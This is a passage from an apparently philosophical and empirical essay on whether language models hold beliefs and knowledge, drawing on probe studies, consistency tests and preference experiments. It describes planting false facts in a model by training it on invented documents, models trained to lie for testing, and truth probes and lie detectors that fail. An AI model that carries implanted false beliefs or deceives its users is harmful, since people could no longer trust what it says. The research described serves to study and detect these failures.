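A model could choose consistently and still be wrong about the reasons for its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and name the attribute that mattered most. Each drug, for example, was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it.

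From each model's earlier choices, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave each attribute. Here is how the method works, with invented weights. Drug A is one level better than drug B in efficacy, which has a weight of 1.5, and two levels better in durability, which has a weight of 0.9. It is one level worse in safety, which has a weight of 1.2. The total in favour of A is

$$(1 \times 1.5) + (2 \times 0.9) - (1 \times 1.2) = 2.1$$

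This gives an 89 per cent chance that the model chooses A. Durability contributes the most (1.8), so the method identifies it as the attribute that drove the choice.

The estimated weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one the method identified only 61.0 per cent of the time. The models were not naming attributes at random, because when Freedman and Toni replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

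The question's wording may cause part of the mismatch. In the invented example, a model that named efficacy would count as wrong, although efficacy has the largest weight and "most important" could easily mean that. Close calls also account for some of it, since the disagreement fell to 11 per cent when one attribute clearly contributed most. But the mismatch is not just a matter of definition. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred attributes differed and removed each attribute from the description in turn. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the stated one.

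The models they tested, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, were fairly small, so the result may not hold for the best ones. The result is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding, since reporting how likely something is differs from reporting why one made a choice. People are often bad at explaining their choices too. A priority that shows in a model's choices but that it can't reliably state is close to implicit knowledge in the original sense. It is less clearly a belief, because giving efficacy more weight than safety sounds more like a preference.

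### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and see how widely it affects the model's answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to convince a 70-billion-parameter Llama model of 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the model's internal numbers directly, and training it on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted.

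To test whether the model used the claim, they had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. None of these requests mentioned the claim. They then challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and having a second model argue against the claim for four rounds.

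Direct editing did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim but not others. The persuasive prompt affected the oven code and the estimates, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. Training on documents worked best. The model applied most of the claims widely and defended them in argument, citing details from the invented documents. More time to think made hardly any difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a combined method that trains a model to accept facts supplied in its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the facts when challenged repeatedly.

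The pressure tests are useful because a claim that the model repeats only until someone objects looks more like part of a role than a belief. But resistance does not always suggest belief, since a belief should respond to good evidence, and the second model was right and pointed out real contradictions.

Training was less effective at instilling obviously false claims. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text. The model had some of the dispositions of a believer and lacked others, so it makes little sense to insist that it either believed the law or did not. Schwitzgebel would presumably call this an in-between case, and that seems right.

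### How much consistency knowledge requires

Knowledge may require more consistency than belief, or less, depending on the definition. Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions to language models:

| What knowing a fact requires | How consistent the model must be |
|---|---|
| A true belief within a coherent system of beliefs | It must believe everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it |
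| A true belief with a justification | It must have a good reason for the fact, but its other beliefs may conflict |
| Nothing more basic than knowledge itself | On the loosest reading, it need only state the fact |
| A true belief that comes from aiming at the truth | This depends on how it reached the belief, not on its other answers |
| A true belief that helps it make correct predictions | It must usually be right about relevant consequences |

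Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions on a small Llama model. It said that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two claims together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that by the first definition the model does not know that they are. By the second it does, since it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals despite laying eggs. It also knows this by the last definition, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is nearly always a good guide.

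The contradiction is doubtful, though. People who say that mammals don't lay eggs are usually generalizing, as when they say that birds fly, and they don't take it back when they come across a platypus or a penguin. An investigator would have to ask the model whether *all* mammals bear live young before concluding that it is inconsistent.

The first definition demands too much. It would require anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic to know every theorem they imply, and no mathematician does. Requiring someone to be right about most of the relevant consequences is much closer to how we judge people. It also makes knowledge a matter of degree that depends on which consequences we count as relevant.

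### The model, the role or the conversation

Inconsistency counts against a belief only if the conflicting answers come from the same believer. If one juror thinks the defendant is guilty and another thinks he is innocent, neither is being inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder mention three candidates for the believer: the model as a whole, the model in a particular role, and the model in a single conversation. The choice affects how we should classify conflicting answers:

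| Conflicting answers | Believer: the model | Believer: the role | Believer: the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" and "Sydney" in two fresh conversations, with no assigned role | Inconsistent | Inconsistent, if the usual assistant is one role | Two believers disagree |
| "Canberra" as the usual assistant, "Sydney" as a schoolchild in another conversation | Inconsistent, unless the role masks a belief | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |
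| "Canberra", then "Sydney", in one conversation with the same role and no new evidence | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

If each conversation is a separate believer, conflicting answers in most rewording tests show only that different believers disagree, because researchers usually put each wording to the model in a fresh conversation. But the agreement between Smolin and Wilder's 16 responses would then also be agreement between separate believers. We would need to explain why they agree so well, and the obvious explanation is that they share a model.

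To measure how much a model's answers depend on the conversation, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which reasoning the model had just written. For instance, a model might give consistently higher estimates after reasoning that focused on how little a Werewolf player had said than after reasoning that did not. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually still helped predict answers that followed another, but less well than answers that followed the same reasoning did.

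Keeling and Street assume that a model's degrees of confidence must be encoded in its weights, the numbers that training produces. This seems too simple, because the model's estimates vary between conversations while its weights stay the same. The reversal failures also seem to support this objection. A model that has learned about Daphne Barrington in only one direction can answer the reverse question when the fact is in the prompt, but it loses that ability when the conversation ends.

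It is less convincing to attribute separate beliefs to the roles a model plays, at least for simple facts. A model playing a schoolchild who is bad at geography has to avoid naming Australia's capital correctly, and it could hardly do so reliably without making some use of the right answer. If it does use the right answer, it is simpler to say that the model has one belief about the capital than that the schoolchild has a different one.

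Some beliefs probably belong to the model and others to a single conversation. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in nearly every conversation, however the question is worded, the belief is best attributed to the model, and an occasional "Sydney" needs explaining. But if it suspects a particular Werewolf player, that suspicion belongs to the conversation in which it read the transcript and thought about it. Another conversation about the same game can end with a different suspect without the model contradicting itself, just as two detectives can read the same file and disagree.

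## When answers and internal measurements disagree

Google's model Gemma 2 9B is most likely to answer "BMW" when asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, and BMW makes an engine with the same name. In a thousand attempts, the model never answered "Volvo Buses". But when researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct, it scored "Volvo Buses" higher than any other answer they tried. If the model knows who makes the bus, its ordinary answers understate what it knows.

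### Scoring a probe against a model's answers

A comparison of this kind usually has five steps:

1. Collect statements, or questions paired with answers, and label each one correct or incorrect.
2. Run each item through the model and record its activity at one layer, usually at the last word, because activity at earlier words can't reflect what comes later.
3. Train a probe on some of the items. The model itself doesn't change.
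4. Apply the probe to the remaining items, which should concern different facts.
5. Score the model's own output on those items and compare the two results.

A typical probe multiplies each recorded number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If $h$ is the list of recorded numbers, and $w$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

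In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could learn to recognise true sentences by itself. They trained probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. On statements about animals, these probes had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. With the trained model's weights, every probe had an AUC of 1, so the probes were relying on something the model had learned in training.

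The fifth step can use either a model's text or its probabilities, since both are part of its output. As with grammar, the probabilities may show a preference that is missing from the answers.

### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculate

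$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The scores can come from the model's output or from a probe. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a probe gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any score based on output.

They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. One output score was the probability of producing the answer. Another was the probability of replying "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. For the Volvo B58, Gemma's scores were:

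| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of producing the answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight.

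The probe's average score was higher than the best output score for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40 per cent of the best output score, so if that score were 0.50, the probe's would be 0.70. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. For 7.2 per cent of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

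Those cases are hard to explain if the probe merely favours answers the model finds likely. The correct answers in the probe's training data were the model's first choices, so a probe that had learned to favour likely answers should have ranked an answer the model never gives near the bottom.

But ranking the right answer first is a fairly low standard for knowledge. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465, so it rated even the best answer as more likely wrong than right, and it put "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". This still meets the definition of perfect knowledge. A detective who thinks the gardener is the most likely culprit, but probably innocent, does not know that the gardener did it. Gekhman and colleagues also used one wording for each question and didn't check related facts, such as whether the model treats the B58 as a bus.

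### When the answer is only badly calibrated

A probe can also do better than a model's answers because it is better calibrated. A well-calibrated source is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 70 per cent. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with answers in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions. For GPT-J, their advantage ranged from less than one percentage point to more than 20.

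Some researchers had described such disagreements as deception. Liu and colleagues used that word only when the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. They found a significant number of these cases in only one of the three sets, and there the probe also made many mistakes. More often, either the probe or the model had low confidence. For example, when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, a model might give "yes" a probability of 70 per cent, while the probe gives it about 50 per cent. In such cases, the probe scores better largely because it is less confident in wrong answers.

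The probe and the answers were also good at different questions. Averaging their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5 per cent, compared with 88.6 for the probe alone and 84.1 for the answers alone. This gain is evidence against the view that the probe read the model's real opinion and the answers only distorted it. The comparison was also not quite fair, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets.

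Calibration can't directly explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because raising or lowering all the scores for a question by the same amount doesn't change their order. It explains much more when the question has a yes-or-no answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

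The margin is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". It was always positive, which is why the model always said yes, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions, and its AUC was 0.89. Most of the apparently hidden information was in the output scores. Moving the threshold from zero to a number estimated from other problems raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an eight-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

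Villuri and colleagues use these measurements to sort uninformative answers into three kinds. If the margin ranks well, the answers are miscalibrated. If the probe does well and the margin doesn't, information inside the model is not reaching its output. If neither does well, as when the small model had to work out where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, there may be nothing to find. They tested only small models on artificial problems, but comparing the probe with the margin takes little extra work, and a claim of hidden knowledge is hard to take seriously if it compares the probe only with the final answer.

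A 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B examined a different disagreement, between what the model represents about a question and whether it declines to answer. Researchers gave it 3,369 questions, about a third of which had no knowable answer, for example because they were hypothetical or asked about the future. A probe distinguished the two groups with 97.4 per cent accuracy, giving each group equal weight. But the model declined only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions and, based on the published counts, about 27 per cent of the answerable ones, so whether a question was answerable made little difference to whether the model tried to answer it.

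On average, the model's internal activity was slightly further towards the unanswerable side for the unanswerable questions it answered than for the ones it declined. This suggests that the questions it answered were not borderline cases. The model's representation of answerability seems to be separate from its tendency to abstain.

The probe's ability to identify unanswerable questions doesn't mean the model knew it had no answer and bluffed. One can reasonably say something about a hypothetical question, and a model that declines an answerable question may not know the answer. The probe may also have detected another property the unanswerable questions shared, such as implausibility, and the researchers did not alter the representation to see whether the model's behaviour would change.

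### What a truth probe reads

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether probes trained to tell true sentences from false ones still work on negated sentences. They trained the probes on the internal activity of a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on sentences about scientific facts left out of training, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific sentences and some negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53 to 60 per cent.

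A probe that scores below chance on negated sentences picks up a signal that points to the wrong answer for them. This would happen if the probe responded to the familiar connection between the earth and orbiting the sun but responded only weakly to "doesn't".

Collin Burns and others proposed a way to train a probe without labels. The probe must assign probabilities to a sentence and its negation that add up to about 1, and it must avoid giving both 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on the same model, the probes met these requirements almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. Most had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation. A probe can meet the requirements this way because only one sentence in each pair contains the negation, just as only one is true.

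Later work makes the failure look less general. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, worked on four for Llama 3.1 8B and worked on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They concluded that the inconsistency had been in the weaker models rather than in the probes, though they counted any result above chance as success. Lennart Bürger and others explained the failure differently in 2024. They found that models represent truth along two dimensions of their internal activity. One separates true from false sentences whether or not they are negated, and the other reverses direction when a sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can easily fail to separate the two.

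*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports both general and specialised truth directions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others. But they did little better than chance when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, which is one of the possibilities we wanted to test when a chat model goes along with "Sydney". A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, including this one. So a probe can fail in a new situation even if the model has a general representation of truth, and an investigator can't assume that a particular probe has found that representation.

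Role-play causes similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and many of the probes failed. To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers separated truth from other properties in three tests. In one, a prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to judge "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the second, the false answer was more likely than the true one, and in the third, a character privately believed something false. All eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, trained on data that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three.

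### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even if a probe accurately detects whether a sentence is true, the model may not use that information. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can forecast prices very well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and keeps buying shares based on his own.

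The way to find out whether a model uses what a probe reads is to intervene on the model's internal activity. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features once by how closely they matched the direction the probe reads and once by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

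When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that were on both lists, 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. The probe therefore used a mixture of features, many of which had little effect on the answers. The contrast was smaller, 12.2 against 8.5 per cent, when the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half.

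Even the features that mattered did not behave much like beliefs about individual statements. In one set of 800 statements, removing them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", regardless of which answer was correct. Ying and colleagues found something similar when they pushed a smaller Llama model's activity along its truth directions. Most specialised directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, but the general direction slightly weakened it. Evidently, a direction that is good for detecting truth can still be a bad way to influence what the model says.

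### Three readings of a disagreement

On the first reading, the model knows that Volvo Buses makes the B58 and its answers conceal this, though not necessarily on purpose. A representationalist can accept this reading if the state that the probe detects has the right content and plays the right causal role.

On the second reading, the model contains the information, as an encyclopaedia does, but doesn't know the fact. Shanahan would presumably take this view. So would a representationalist who found that the model never used the information.

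Dispositionalists and interpretationists will prefer a third reading, that the model is disposed to give the right answer but the usual question fails to elicit it. The figures for the Volvo B58 already suggest this. Gemma almost never produced "Volvo Buses", but when asked whether that answer was correct, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98. It did the same for "BMW Group", so asking this way did not separate the right answer from a wrong one in this case. Across all the models and question types, however, this score did better than the probability of producing the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that hidden knowledge may often be like this. The models it tested found reversed questions harder than direct ones when they had to supply the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

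Models can also answer more accurately when given more time. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B simple factual questions up to 100 times each, with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they almost never reached without it. In one test, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the repeated words "Let me think.", and its accuracy still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. Those words contain no clue to the answer, so the additional correct answers must have come from something the model had stored. Nobody has shown that these are the same facts a probe would have found.

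An experiment to separate the three readings should begin with questions on which a probe ranks the right answer first and every score based on output fails, so that calibration can't explain the difference. The investigator would then do two things. She would ask in other ways, for instance by letting the model reason, or by having it decide where to order spare parts for a B58 bus. She would also remove the state that the probe reads and see what changes, with a random removal of the same size for comparison. The readings predict different results:

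| Reading | Asking in other ways | Removing the state the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | Direct questions still fail, but the model orders the parts from the right company | It stops ordering from the right company |
| Information that is not knowledge | Everything still fails | It has no more effect than a random removal |
| A disposition that the usual question misses | A better direct question reliably gets the right answer | The better question stops working |

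Removing a state is more informative here than inserting one, because the fact-editing experiments showed that an inserted state can control answers that it didn't control before. The investigator should also vary the tasks, as Friedman and Duede recommend, since a state might matter only for ordering parts.

The results might not match any row. If the model answers correctly when given a better question, and removing the state makes no difference, the model probably knows the fact, but the probe was detecting something else. The first and third rows are also more similar than they appear. A model that orders parts from the right company has a disposition to act on the fact, so a dispositionalist could credit it with the knowledge too. The real dispute is over the second row. Someone who thinks that storing a fact is enough for knowing it will say that the model knows who makes the bus, even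 though the stored fact doesn't affect anything the model does.

Before relying on such an experiment, we would want to try it on models whose beliefs we already know, but those are hard to find. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report that many models trained to lie for test purposes do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They made 13 new models and confirmed the hidden beliefs from the models' written reasoning and behaviour on other tasks. They concluded that current lie detectors, including probes, cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Because they used output to confirm the hidden beliefs, our confidence in even a probe that passed their tests would depend partly on what models write.
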